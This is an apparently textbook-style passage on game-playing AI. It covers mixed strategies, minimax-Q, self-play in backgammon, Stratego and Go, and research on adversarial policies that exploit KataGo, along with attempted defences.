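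The idea of an opponent came from board games, through minimax search and training a program against a copy of itself. Board games were also convenient for testing learning. Samuel chose a game because it has a clear goal, people who can judge the play, and definite, known rules, which he said many economically important problems lack. But a win comes only at the end of a game, and his program needed something to measure after every move. He therefore had it learn from a substitute for winning, even though the rules of checkers define a win exactly.

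## Simulated soccer and Stratego: when a rational opponent forces random play

In chess, checkers and noughts and crosses, the players take turns and both see the whole board, so a perfect player never needs to act at random. Even if it published its policy in advance, its opponent could do no better than the minimax value. This stops being true when both players move at the same time, or when one can hide information from the other.

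In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A player who always shows rock loses every round to an opponent who notices and shows paper, and any other predictable choice fails in the same way. A player who shows each hand with probability 1/3 averages 0 whatever the opponent does. A rule like this that gives each action a probability is called a *mixed strategy*.

A little algebra shows that nothing does better. Let $p_R$, $p_P$ and $p_S$ be the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, and let $V$ be the average score that the mixture guarantees. Then

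$$p_P - p_S \ge V, \qquad p_S - p_R \ge V, \qquad p_R - p_P \ge V,$$

where the inequalities cover an opponent who shows rock, paper and scissors respectively. The left-hand sides add up to 0, so $V$ cannot be more than 0. If $V$ is 0, the inequalities also force the three probabilities to be equal. Someone who shows rock half the time and the other two a quarter each averages −0.25 against paper.

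When both players use the even mixture, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is an *equilibrium*. But the even mixture still averages 0 against someone who always shows rock, although playing paper would win every round.

### Markov games and minimax-Q

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley extended such choices to games with many states. In the model from his *Stochastic Games* (1953), both players choose an action at once, and the state and the two actions determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. Every pair of actions also carries some chance of ending the game, as the lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* explain. Shapley proved that such a game, if it is two-player and zero-sum, has an equilibrium in which each player's probabilities of choosing each action depend only on the current state. In *Stochastic games*, Solan and Vieille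 (2015) call Shapley's model the first general dynamic model of a game.

Michael Littman brought the model to reinforcement learning in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994). A Markov decision process is a *Markov game* whose opponent has only one action, and rock-paper-scissors is a Markov game with only one state. Littman first thought of Markov games as a generalisation of Markov decision processes, but he noted in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that Shapley's model was four years older.

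A Markov decision process always has a policy that is at least as good as any other in every state. Most Markov games have no such policy, because a policy's performance depends on the opponent. Littman therefore judged each policy by its result against the opponent it performs worst against.

His algorithm, *minimax-Q*, modifies Christopher Watkins's *Q-learning*. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, an estimate of the return from taking that action and playing as well as possible afterwards. After receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it updates the number by

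$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big].$$

The opponent does not appear in this rule, because the learner treats it as part of the environment. Minimax-Q instead keeps a number for each pair of actions, $a$ by the learner and $o$ by the opponent:

$$Q(s,a,o) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,o) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,\big],$$

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{o}\,\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(s,a,o).$$

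The maximum runs over all mixed strategies $\pi$ in state $s$. The minimum runs only over single actions, because an opponent who knows the mixture can always do as well with one reply as with a mixture of replies. Learning is slow because every step requires solving a set of inequalities, like those for rock-paper-scissors, to find the best $\pi$. When players take turns, a maximum and minimum over single moves are enough.

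Suppose an attacker can run through a gap on the left or on the right, and the defender must guess which one to cover. The learned numbers are:

| | Defender covers left | Defender covers right |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker goes left | 0 | 1 |
| Attacker goes right | 0.5 | 0 |

If the attacker goes left with probability $p$, the expected result is $0.5(1-p)$ when the defender covers left and $p$ when the defender covers right. The smaller of these two values is largest when they are equal, at $p = 1/3$, so $V = 1/3$. The attacker uses the more valuable gap only a third of the time because the defender has more reason to guard it. Ordinary Q-learning against a defender who covers each side equally often would learn values of 0.5 for left and 0.25 for right. The attacker would then always go left, and a defender who noticed could stop every attack.

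### Littman's soccer experiment

Littman tested the algorithm on a simplified soccer game. Two players stand on different squares of a four-by-five grid, and one has the ball. A state consists of the two positions and who has the ball, so there are 20 × 19 × 2 = 760 states. On each turn both players choose to move north, south, east or west or to stand still, and the computer carries out the two choices in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the ball goes to the player standing there, so a good defender stands where the attacker wants to go.

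A player scores a point by stepping into the correct goal with the ball. Both players then return to their starting squares, and the ball goes to one of them at random. The discount factor was 0.9. A defender standing in the way can block any fixed choice by the attacker indefinitely, but an attacker who chooses at random between standing still and stepping around will eventually get past.

Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning. For each algorithm, one learner practised against an opponent that moved at random and the other against a second learner of the same design. He then froze the policies and tested each against three opponents. The first was the random opponent. The second was a hand-built policy with simple fixed rules for scoring and blocking, which won 99.5 per cent of its games against the random opponent. The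 third was a separate challenger, trained by ordinary Q-learning to beat the policy being tested. The challenger could treat that policy as part of the environment because it no longer changed.

Each match lasted 100,000 steps. To imitate discounting, the computer ended the game in a draw with probability 0.1 at every step. Littman's results table excludes these draws and gives the percentage of games each policy won, with the number of completed games in brackets.

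| Algorithm and training opponent | Against random | Against hand-built | Against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random | 99.3 (6,500) | 48.1 (4,300) | 35.0 (4,300) |
| Minimax-Q, another learner | 99.3 (7,200) | 53.7 (5,300) | 37.5 (4,400) |
| Q-learning, random | 99.4 (11,300) | 26.1 (14,300) | 0.0 (5,500) |
| Q-learning, another learner | 99.5 (8,600) | 76.3 (3,300) | 0.0 (1,200) |

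Ordinary Q-learning and minimax-Q had almost identical win rates against the random opponent, but they played different numbers of games. After practising against that same opponent, Q-learning scored about 11,200 goals in 100,000 steps and minimax-Q about 6,500. Minimax-Q scored fewer because it assumed a rational opponent and kept guarding against clever blocks that a random player makes only by accident.

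Neither policy from ordinary Q-learning scored a goal against its challenger. Q-learning settles on one action per state, and any deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. Self-play against another learner was not enough to produce the randomness that the game requires.

Minimax-Q did much better but fell short of the theoretical optimum. Because the game is symmetrical, an optimal policy would win at least half of its completed games against any challenger. The better of Littman's two minimax policies lost five games in eight. Littman blamed insufficient training for the shortfall and described that policy as beatable "but only barely so", which understates its losses.

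The results against the hand-built opponent were the least informative. Q-learning won 76.3 per cent of its games after training against another learner and 26.1 per cent after training against random play. Littman found that the stronger policy had, by luck, learned a defence that was perfect against this opponent. He thought a slightly different opponent could have reversed the result, and with only one trained policy of each kind, he could not average out the luck.

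Critics later asked why an agent should stop learning before the test. If an opponent took advantage of its favouring one action too heavily, they argued, it could adjust, and might never need a mixed strategy. Littman had partly answered this in 1994, when he noted that an opponent can deliberately lead an adapting agent into bad habits and then exploit them. In his retrospective he granted that separating training from testing was awkward, but still thought it reasonable to want a finished policy that is hard to exploit. He accepted more fully the criticism that an uncooperative training opponent may keep the learner away from much of the game, and that minimax-Q can then play very badly in states it has hardly seen.

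### Bluffing in Stratego

Littman's soccer players moved at the same time but could see the whole pitch. In Stratego, a board game that resembles a battle between two armies, the players take turns but cannot see what the enemy pieces are. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on their first four rows and wins by capturing the enemy Flag. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players learn what the two pieces are, and the lower-ranked one usually leaves the board. Bombs and the Flag cannot move.

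A player who always hid the Flag in the same corner would soon lose it, so the arrangement has to vary. Bluffing also calls for mixing. Suppose a player's hidden piece is equally likely to be strong or weak. The player can advance it towards an enemy piece, which then retreats or stands its ground. A retreat is worth 1 to the player. If the enemy stands, a strong piece gains 2 and a weak one loses 1. A piece that stays back gets 0. Strong pieces always advance, and the only question is how often weak ones should:

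| Weak pieces advance | Average if the enemy retreats | Average if the enemy stands |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.5 | 1 |
| Half the time | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always | 1 | 0.5 |

Bluffing half the time guarantees 0.75, while always or never bluffing guarantees only 0.5. The bluffs also make the strong pieces more valuable, because an enemy who never met a bluff would always retreat. A player therefore cannot work out the right move for a weak piece without considering what they would have done with a strong one. Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* that each bluff is worth less the more the opponent expects it.

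Earlier programs for hidden-information games such as poker converted the game into a form that accounts for everything a player might hold. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that this is practical for Texas hold'em, with 1,326 possible hands, but not for Stratego, with more than 10³³ possible arrangements. Their program, Ataraxos, was the first to beat the best human players at Stratego. *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

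### How Ataraxos handles hidden pieces

Ataraxos learned without human games, by playing 163 million games against itself. One neural network arranges the pieces and another chooses the moves. Both give probabilities for the available options rather than a single choice. The researchers trained both with a policy gradient method and the usual rewards for a win, a draw and a loss.

The full state includes the identities of the enemy's pieces, which are hidden from the move network. Its input is the visible board and a record of how each piece has behaved, such as whether it has moved, threatened a known piece or run away from one. A piece that has moved cannot be a Bomb, and one that ran away from a Captain is probably not a General, although the opponent could be bluffing.

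Self-play in games with hidden information tends to cycle between strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, if a program plays rock too often, its copy does better by favouring paper. Scissors then becomes the best answer, followed by rock again, so neither copy settles on playing all three equally often. Sokota and colleagues damped these cycles by limiting the size of each update and adding KL penalties, which grow as a policy moves away from a reference policy. For moves, one reference policy picked a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it. The researchers began training with large updates and a strong pull towards randomness, then reduced both together. When they reduced the pull too quickly, the program improved fast but then became predictable, which often made it easy to exploit.

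A third network, the *belief network*, estimates what the hidden pieces are. The researchers trained it on the program's own games, where the true answer is available. Before each move, Ataraxos does the following:

1. It uses the belief network to draw plausible identities for the enemy's hidden pieces.
2. For each candidate move, it plays on from these positions, with its move network choosing for both sides. In the match against the human champion it looked 40 moves ahead, counting each side's move separately.
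3. It averages the move network's predictions of the result over the positions it reaches.
4. It shifts its move probabilities towards the candidates with the higher averages, and draws its move at random from the new probabilities.

Suppose attacking a hidden piece is worth an average of +0.3 in the 70 per cent of samples where the piece is weak, and −0.4 in the 30 per cent where it is a Bomb. The attack is then worth 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.09. If a quiet move is worth 0.05, Ataraxos becomes more likely to attack, but does not always do so.

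The samples and the continuations both assume that the opponent arranges and moves pieces as Ataraxos would. Samuel's checkers program made much the same assumption. The researchers found that relying on it too heavily weakens play. The move network alone had a rating of 2,095, and adding the search raised this to 2,218. When they removed the KL penalty, which keeps the search close to the move network's own probabilities, the rating fell to 1,733 because the program chose moves that exploited the peculiarities of its own network and failed against other opponents.

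### The match against Pim Niemeijer

Pim Niemeijer has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. He played Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks, and won 1 game, drew 4 and lost 15. He was in roughly the position of one of Littman's challengers. He knew the program would not adapt to him, so any weakness he found would still be there in the next game, and the researchers paid him extra for wins and draws. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games and lost 2.

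The Stratego agent's play was visibly random. It enclosed its Flag with Bombs about two-thirds of the time, often enough to protect the Flag but not so often that an opponent could count on finding Bombs around it. Players reported that its pieces were hard to read. It used some bluffs less often than people do, and it also used bluffs that people consider far too risky.

DeepMind's earlier program, DeepNash (2022), learned Stratego by self-play but, unlike Ataraxos, did not search before moving. It won 19 games and lost 9 at the 2023 world championship, where Niemeijer was among those who beat it. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million, compared with less than $8,000 for Ataraxos, and took about 34 times as many games. The two programs never played each other because DeepMind told the researchers that DeepNash's code no longer ran.

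Twenty games against one person, however strong, are a much weaker test than Littman's, in which a computer trained each challenger against a fixed policy. The exact measure is *exploitability*, the amount an opponent could win by playing the best possible reply to a fixed policy. Stratego is far too large for that calculation. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) made it possible for five smaller games and compared more than 7,000 training runs. Methods based on game theory did no better than general-purpose policy gradients. Several of the Ataraxos researchers also worked on that study, and its result supports their approach. It suggests that a learner can find a mixed strategy that is hard to exploit without solving for a minimax mixture at every step, which Littman's learner did.

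Ataraxos also missed few wins against weak opponents. It won 97 to 99 out of 100 games against each of five older Stratego programs, so a program designed to exploit their particular faults could have won at most three more against any of them. In rock-paper-scissors, the even mixture gains nothing from a foolish opponent, because every hand does equally well against the mixture. But in Stratego, a player who wastes strong pieces loses them even to an opponent who was not trying to provoke the mistake.

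## Backgammon and Go: learning by playing against oneself

Ataraxos learned Stratego by playing against itself. Other programs had already reached expert level this way, first in backgammon and then in Go. In both games the players take turns and can see the whole board, so self-play only has to produce good moves, not a mixed strategy. A copy of the program takes the place of the rational opponent in minimax.

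### TD-Gammon

Backgammon is a race between two sets of 15 checkers that move in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. The players take turns rolling two dice and moving by the numbers rolled. A checker that lands on an enemy checker standing alone sends it back to the start. The first player to take every checker off the board wins the stake, or double the stake (a *gammon*) if the loser has not yet taken any off. The state is the position of the checkers, the roll and whose turn it is, and an action is a legal way to play the roll.

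Deep search is impractical in this game. Two dice can produce 21 different rolls, and a roll allows about 20 legal moves on average, so each further move multiplies the number of positions by several hundred. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a program that instead learned to judge positions. TD-Gammon, which he built at IBM, is a neural network with four outputs. They estimate the chances of an ordinary win for White, a gammon for White, an ordinary win for Black and a gammon for Black. Suppose the outputs are 0.45, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.10. A gammon counts double, so the value of the position to White, in points, is

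$$0.45 + 2(0.15) - 0.30 - 2(0.10) = 0.25.$$

The program scored the position after each legal move and chose the move with the best value for the side playing it. The same network played both sides.

The program made a temporal-difference update after every move. No table could hold an entry for each of the more than 10²⁰ positions, so the update changed the network's weights, which also changed its estimates for similar positions. Tesauro used a version called TD(λ), which also applies part of each correction to positions earlier in the game. With λ = 0.7, the latest estimate gets the full correction, the one before it gets 0.7 of it, and the one before that gets 0.49. Later versions of the program used λ = 0, which worked about as well and halved the computation.

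The last update of each game used the actual result. Samuel's checkers program had no such anchor.

The network's weights started out random, so its early play was random too. Early games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit exposed enemy checkers and protect its own, but it took tens of thousands of games to learn subtler ideas.

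### Self-play compared with imitation

Tesauro had already built a backgammon network, Neurogammon, using supervised learning. He played 400 games against himself and trained the program to prefer the moves he had chosen. He also gave it hand-made inputs for ideas experts use, such as the strength of a blockade. Neurogammon won the backgammon tournament at the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

The first TD-Gammon network had none of Neurogammon's hand-made inputs, only the number of checkers on each point. After 200,000 games against itself, it played about as well as Neurogammon. When Tesauro added the hand-made inputs, it became much stronger than Neurogammon. This second comparison is a fairer test of self-play against learning from expert games, since both programs had the same expert knowledge in their inputs. TD-Gammon still had far more practice, but that is part of the argument for self-play,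 because nobody could have written down hundreds of thousands of expert games for Neurogammon to copy.

A program that imitates experts copies their mistakes. With an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, most experts used the 1 to put a checker on their own five-point, where it was exposed, hoping to secure the point on the next turn. TD-Gammon preferred to move one of its rearmost checkers a single step. Tournament players tried this successfully and gave up the older move within a few years, although it later came back for 2-1.

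TD-Gammon's results against leading players improved from version to version:

| Version | Self-play games | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 300,000 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | Lost 13 points over 51 games |
| 2.0 (1992) | 800,000 | Several top players | Lost 7 points over 38 games |
| 2.1 (1993) | 1.5 million | Bill Robertie | Lost 1 point over 40 games |
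| 3.0 (1995) | 1.5 million | Neil Kazaross | Won a match played to 25 points |
| 3.1 (1998) | More than 6 million | Malcolm Davis | Lost 8 points over 100 games |

Robertie, a former world champion, thought that version 2.1 of TD-Gammon was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best human players. He would have made it the favourite in a long session, because it never got tired. The scores alone cannot establish that, because players may double the stakes during a game with a device called the doubling cube, so a single game can outweigh dozens of others. In 1998 TD-Gammon lost a match by 8 points after losing 32 on one bad double. Tesauro had trained the program without the cube and added a formula for it afterwards, and Robertie had already named doubling as one of the program's few weaknesses.

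From version 2.0 on, the program also looked at the opponent's next turn. For each promising move, it went through the 21 possible rolls $d$, took the opponent's best reply to each, and averaged the results:

$$\sum_d p(d)\,\min_b V(\text{position after roll } d \text{ and reply } b).$$

Each double, such as 3-3, has probability 1/36, and each other roll has probability 2/36. The formula averages over the dice rolls, as a Markov decision process averages over chance outcomes, and minimises over the opponent's choices, as minimax does. TD-Gammon took the opponent's best reply to be the one its own network rated highest for the opponent, so it again assumed an opponent that evaluated positions as it did.

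### What the dice contributed

Unlike the noughts-and-crosses learner, TD-Gammon made no exploratory moves. It always took the move with the highest score, and the dice rolls led it to new positions. Four rolls in a row can come out in 21⁴ = 194,481 ways, so even two identical copies playing this way will soon reach a new position. In a game without dice, the copies would repeat the same game until an update changed one of their moves.

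Dice also make the value of a position easier to learn. In chess, moving one pawn by one square can turn a won position into a lost one. In backgammon, a small difference between two positions usually changes the chance of winning only a little, because many rolls lead to much the same result from either. This helps a network that estimates a position's value from those of similar positions.

In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair argued that TD-Gammon's success owed more to the game of backgammon than to the learning method. They started with a network whose 3,980 weights were all zero and trained it without temporal differences or gradients. A program copied the network, added random noise to the copy's weights, and had the two play a few games. If the copy won clearly enough, the program moved the original network's weights 5 per cent of the way towards the copy's. The games were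 played in pairs, with the same dice rolls and the sides swapped, so that a weaker copy would not win through lucky dice. Their best networks won about 45 per cent of games against PUBEVAL, a program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences.

Pollack and Blair argued that randomness alone could not explain why self-play worked in backgammon. Other researchers had added random moves to games without dice, including Go, generally without success. Pollack and Blair pointed to the reversals in backgammon, where an unlikely roll can turn a nearly lost game around as long as the two sides are still in contact.

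They thought these reversals stopped self-play from settling into a "mediocre stable state", in which neither side exposes the other's mistakes. For example, a program playing itself can draw every game by the same harmless moves. Even if the rules do not allow draws, the two copies could in principle take turns losing on purpose. Backgammon has no draws, and its dice keep disrupting any such pattern.

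Tesauro later objected that the hill-climbing networks had performed far worse than his own, so they did not justify strong conclusions about TD-Gammon. Pollack and Blair had themselves said that their player was not ready for the best humans. Their experiment shows that even a very crude learner can improve a great deal through self-play in backgammon. But nobody had got such a learner to master level, so temporal-difference learning may still have contributed to TD-Gammon's strength.

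### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. The stones do not move, but a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty intersection next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, after White receives a few points as compensation for moving second. Each intersection can be empty, black or white, so there are 3³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁷², possible arrangements, though not all are legal. No stone is worth more than another, so a program cannot judge a position by adding up the values of different pieces, as Shannon's formula does in chess.

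*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the London company DeepMind built its Go program. DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict the human player's move in about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server. On positions outside its training data, the network predicted the player's move correctly 57 per cent of the time.

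They then improved a copy of this network by policy gradient. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which kept it from specialising in beating its latest version, and received a reward of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game. After about 1.3 million games, it won 80 per cent of its games against the original network, which only imitated people. Without any search, it also won 85 per cent against Pachi, an open-source program that simulated 100,000 continuations before each move.

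The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11 per cent of its games against Pachi. That was a different and probably weaker network than the one from which AlphaGo's self-play started, so the rise from 11 to 85 per cent overstates what self-play added, and the 80 per cent result is a better measure.

A second network, the value network, learned to predict the winner from a position. The researchers first trained it on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training data and 0.37 on new games. The researchers then had the improved policy play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. After training on these positions, the two errors were almost equal, at about 0.23.

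AlphaGo combined the networks in a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which grows a game tree one line at a time and spends most of its effort on promising moves. For each move $a$ in position $s$, the search records the number of visits $N(s,a)$ and the average result $Q(s,a)$. It goes down the tree by repeatedly taking the move with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $P(s,a)$ is the probability from a policy network and $c$ grows slowly as the search returns to the position. A move with a high $P$ gets early attention, which fades unless the results are good. At the end of each line, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game, which a simpler and much faster policy played to the finish. It then updated every move along the line. When its time was up, it played the move with the most visits.

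For the probabilities $P$, the network trained to imitate people worked better than the stronger network trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggested this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas policy gradient training concentrates on a single best move. The value network, however, gave better estimates when it was trained on games played by the stronger policy.

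### A value measured against oneself

Ideally, the value of a position would be its result under perfect play by both sides, which is the minimax value. Silver and colleagues acknowledged this, but nobody can compute perfect play in Go. They had the value network estimate something else:

$$v^{p}(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,z \mid \text{both players follow policy } p \text{ from position } s\,],$$

where $z$ is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This is the average result when the policy plays itself. The rational opponent has gone from the definition, and an opponent exactly as good as the program, with the same blind spots, has taken its place.

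Consider a position in which the opponent has one winning reply and loses after all the others. A rational opponent finds the reply, so the minimax value for the program is −1. If the program's policy would play that reply only 5 per cent of the time, the value against itself is

$$0.95\,(1) + 0.05\,(-1) = 0.90.$$

A value network that had learned $v^p$ perfectly would therefore report a nearly certain win in a lost position.

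Search can correct such errors. On the opponent's turns, it uses the same selection rule from the opponent's side. Once it has tried the winning reply and recorded good results, it selects that reply more and more often, and the estimate falls towards the minimax value. But the search may take a long time to first try a reply with a very low $P$. The correction also fails if the value network evaluates the position after the reply incorrectly, because the reply then looks bad even when the search tries it.

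AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. Lee's only win, in the fourth game, depended on his 78th move. DeepMind said afterwards that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a person playing that move at about one in ten thousand. According to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, AlphaGo made a mistake on move 79, but its estimated chance of winning did not fall until around move 87.

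### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, starting from random play as TD-Gammon had. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) also merged AlphaGo's two networks into one, with separate outputs for moves and value, and dropped the quick games played from the end of each line of search.

AlphaGo Zero also replaced the policy gradient, because the final result is a very noisy signal when a game has a couple of hundred moves. It learned from its own search instead. Suppose the network gives three moves the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a search of 1,600 lines then visits them 400, 1,120 and 80 times, which are shares of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. Because the search looks ahead, these shares are usually better probabilities than the network's own, so they become the training target. After training, the network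 gives the second move a higher probability, and a search of the same size can look further into it.

With $\pi_a$ for the shares of visits, $p_a$ for the network's probabilities, $v$ for its predicted value and $z$ for the actual result, training reduces

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a,$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first part pulls the value towards the real result of the game. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the shares found by the search. Samuel had likewise used a search to correct his program's scores.

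Go has no dice to vary the games, so the researchers added randomness to AlphaGo Zero's self-play. The program mixed random noise into the move probabilities at the start of each search. For the first 30 moves of a game, it also chose each move at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited it, instead of always playing the most visited one.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught one was the stronger player.

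AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) present in *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm that Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play*, removed what was still specific to Go:

| | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | Yes | No | No |
| Hand-made inputs about Go tactics | Yes | No | No |
| Quick games at the ends of lines | Yes | No | No |
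| Extra training data from rotating and reflecting the board | Yes | Yes | No |
| Opponent in self-play | Random earlier version | Best version so far | Latest version |

Both successors were still given the rules of the game, which the search needs to work out the position after each move. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, using the same algorithm, and then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs at the time. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Stockfish searched far more positions per second, so AlphaZero's advantage came from how it chose which lines to examine and evaluated the positions they led to.

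### The attack on KataGo

There were reasons to expect a program of this kind to be hard to exploit. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an unexploitable equilibrium. Some researchers had also argued that, in real games such as Go, cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors become rare as skill increases.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. As Littman had done with his soccer players, they froze a finished policy and trained a challenger, or *adversary*, to beat it. During a game, the adversary could only place stones and pass, like any player. The researchers also let it run KataGo's network on any position, which anyone who downloads the program can do.

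The adversary's network began with random weights and would have lost every game to KataGo at full strength, so it started against an early version and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough. AlphaZero's search assumes that the opponent will choose moves as AlphaZero would, which is true in self-play. But the adversary was playing KataGo, so its search took the opponent's moves from KataGo's network.

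The first adversary learned to win by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo had trained with, an area does not count as a player's if stray enemy stones are still in it. The adversary left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory and secured a small corner of its own. KataGo passed before removing them, the adversary passed too, and the adversary won on points. It won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

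This was arguably a quirk of the scoring, because human players would normally agree to remove such stones. Wang and colleagues closed the loophole by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, which hardly affected its strength. They then trained a new adversary, which found a weakness in the play itself. The adversary lets KataGo form a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures all of it at once. KataGo could have saved the group but did not respond to the danger in time.

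| KataGo's search per move | Games the ring-capturing adversary won |
|---|---|
| None, with the passing loophole closed | 100% (1,048 of 1,048) |
| 4,096 positions, with the loophole closed | 95.7% (1,007 of 1,052) |
| 10 million positions, original program | 72% |

The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against the original KataGo at a setting that is already superhuman, while examining only 600 positions per move. More search helped KataGo, but it needed an enormous amount to reduce the adversary's win rate to 72 per cent. This would be expected if the value network misjudges rings, because looking further ahead then produces more positions with the same wrong estimate until a line of play reaches the capture.

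The adversary's training used less than 14 per cent of the computation that went into KataGo, but it did not produce a strong Go player, since human amateurs beat the adversary easily. The results form a cycle of a kind that was expected to disappear at high levels of skill: KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

The win rate also gives a lower limit for KataGo's exploitability, a measure that was infeasible to compute for Stratego. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, an opponent that wins 97 per cent of its games averages 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94. If the players take each colour equally often, no opponent could average more than 0 against perfect play, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.94.

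Littman's deterministic soccer policies failed because they were predictable, whereas KataGo lost because it misjudged the value of a certain kind of position. Its self-play opponent, a copy of itself, made the same error and could not capture a ring of stones, so training never penalised KataGo for forming one.

An experiment with the first adversary tested how much an accurate model of the opponent helps. KataGo searched only 8 positions per move. The adversary won 15 per cent of its games when its own search treated KataGo as playing without search, and 88 per cent when it reproduced KataGo's search in full. Each calculation then took several times as long.

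Wang and colleagues report that human experts learned the adversary's method and consistently beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. This weakens the objection that the test was unrealistic because a human opponent does not have a frozen copy to practise on for millions of moves. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked program on an online server. He even won after giving it nine stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would practically never lose to anyone. The trained adversary also won games against other superhuman programs that it had never played, so the weakness was not peculiar to KataGo.

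### Attempts at a defence

If self-play never produces the dangerous positions, an obvious remedy is to add them to the training. KataGo's developers did this by starting some of its practice games from positions with rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. The second defence alternated, over several rounds, between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against the adversary. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Because a ring is a large structure, the convolutional design might have caused the weakness.

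Some of the defended programs resisted the known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained specifically against it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably again captured rings. The defended programs had apparently learned to recognise the examples they had seen without learning what makes a ring vulnerable. Because the transformer also failed, the convolutional design is unlikely to have been the main cause.

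These results are discouraging because Go is a favourable case for defence. The rules are exact, the program can practise against as many opponents as its owners can train, and its ordinary play is far above human level. Still, each new attack required further training against a frozen program, so a defence can increase the training needed to exploit a program even when it does not prevent exploitation.

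### The match of July 2026

Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the top-ranked player in the world, played three games against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026. He started each game with two extra stones. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. Lee Sedol had lost 1–4 without a handicap in 2016, and Ke Jie of China had lost 0–3 in 2017.

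The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. The article estimates that the two stones were worth about 17 points.

Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, taking the match 2–1. After the second game, he said that he had hoped to win all three, but that even one win had seemed difficult after the first defeat. Nothing in the reports suggests that he tried to capture a ring. In the second game he chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. In the third he again avoided fights where he could and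 protected his lead.

The Chinese news site 观察者网's article *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) stresses that the two sides did not play on equal terms. It also cites the South Korean newspaper *Chosun Ilbo*, which considered the two wins significant because KataGo had won overwhelmingly against other professionals at the same handicap.

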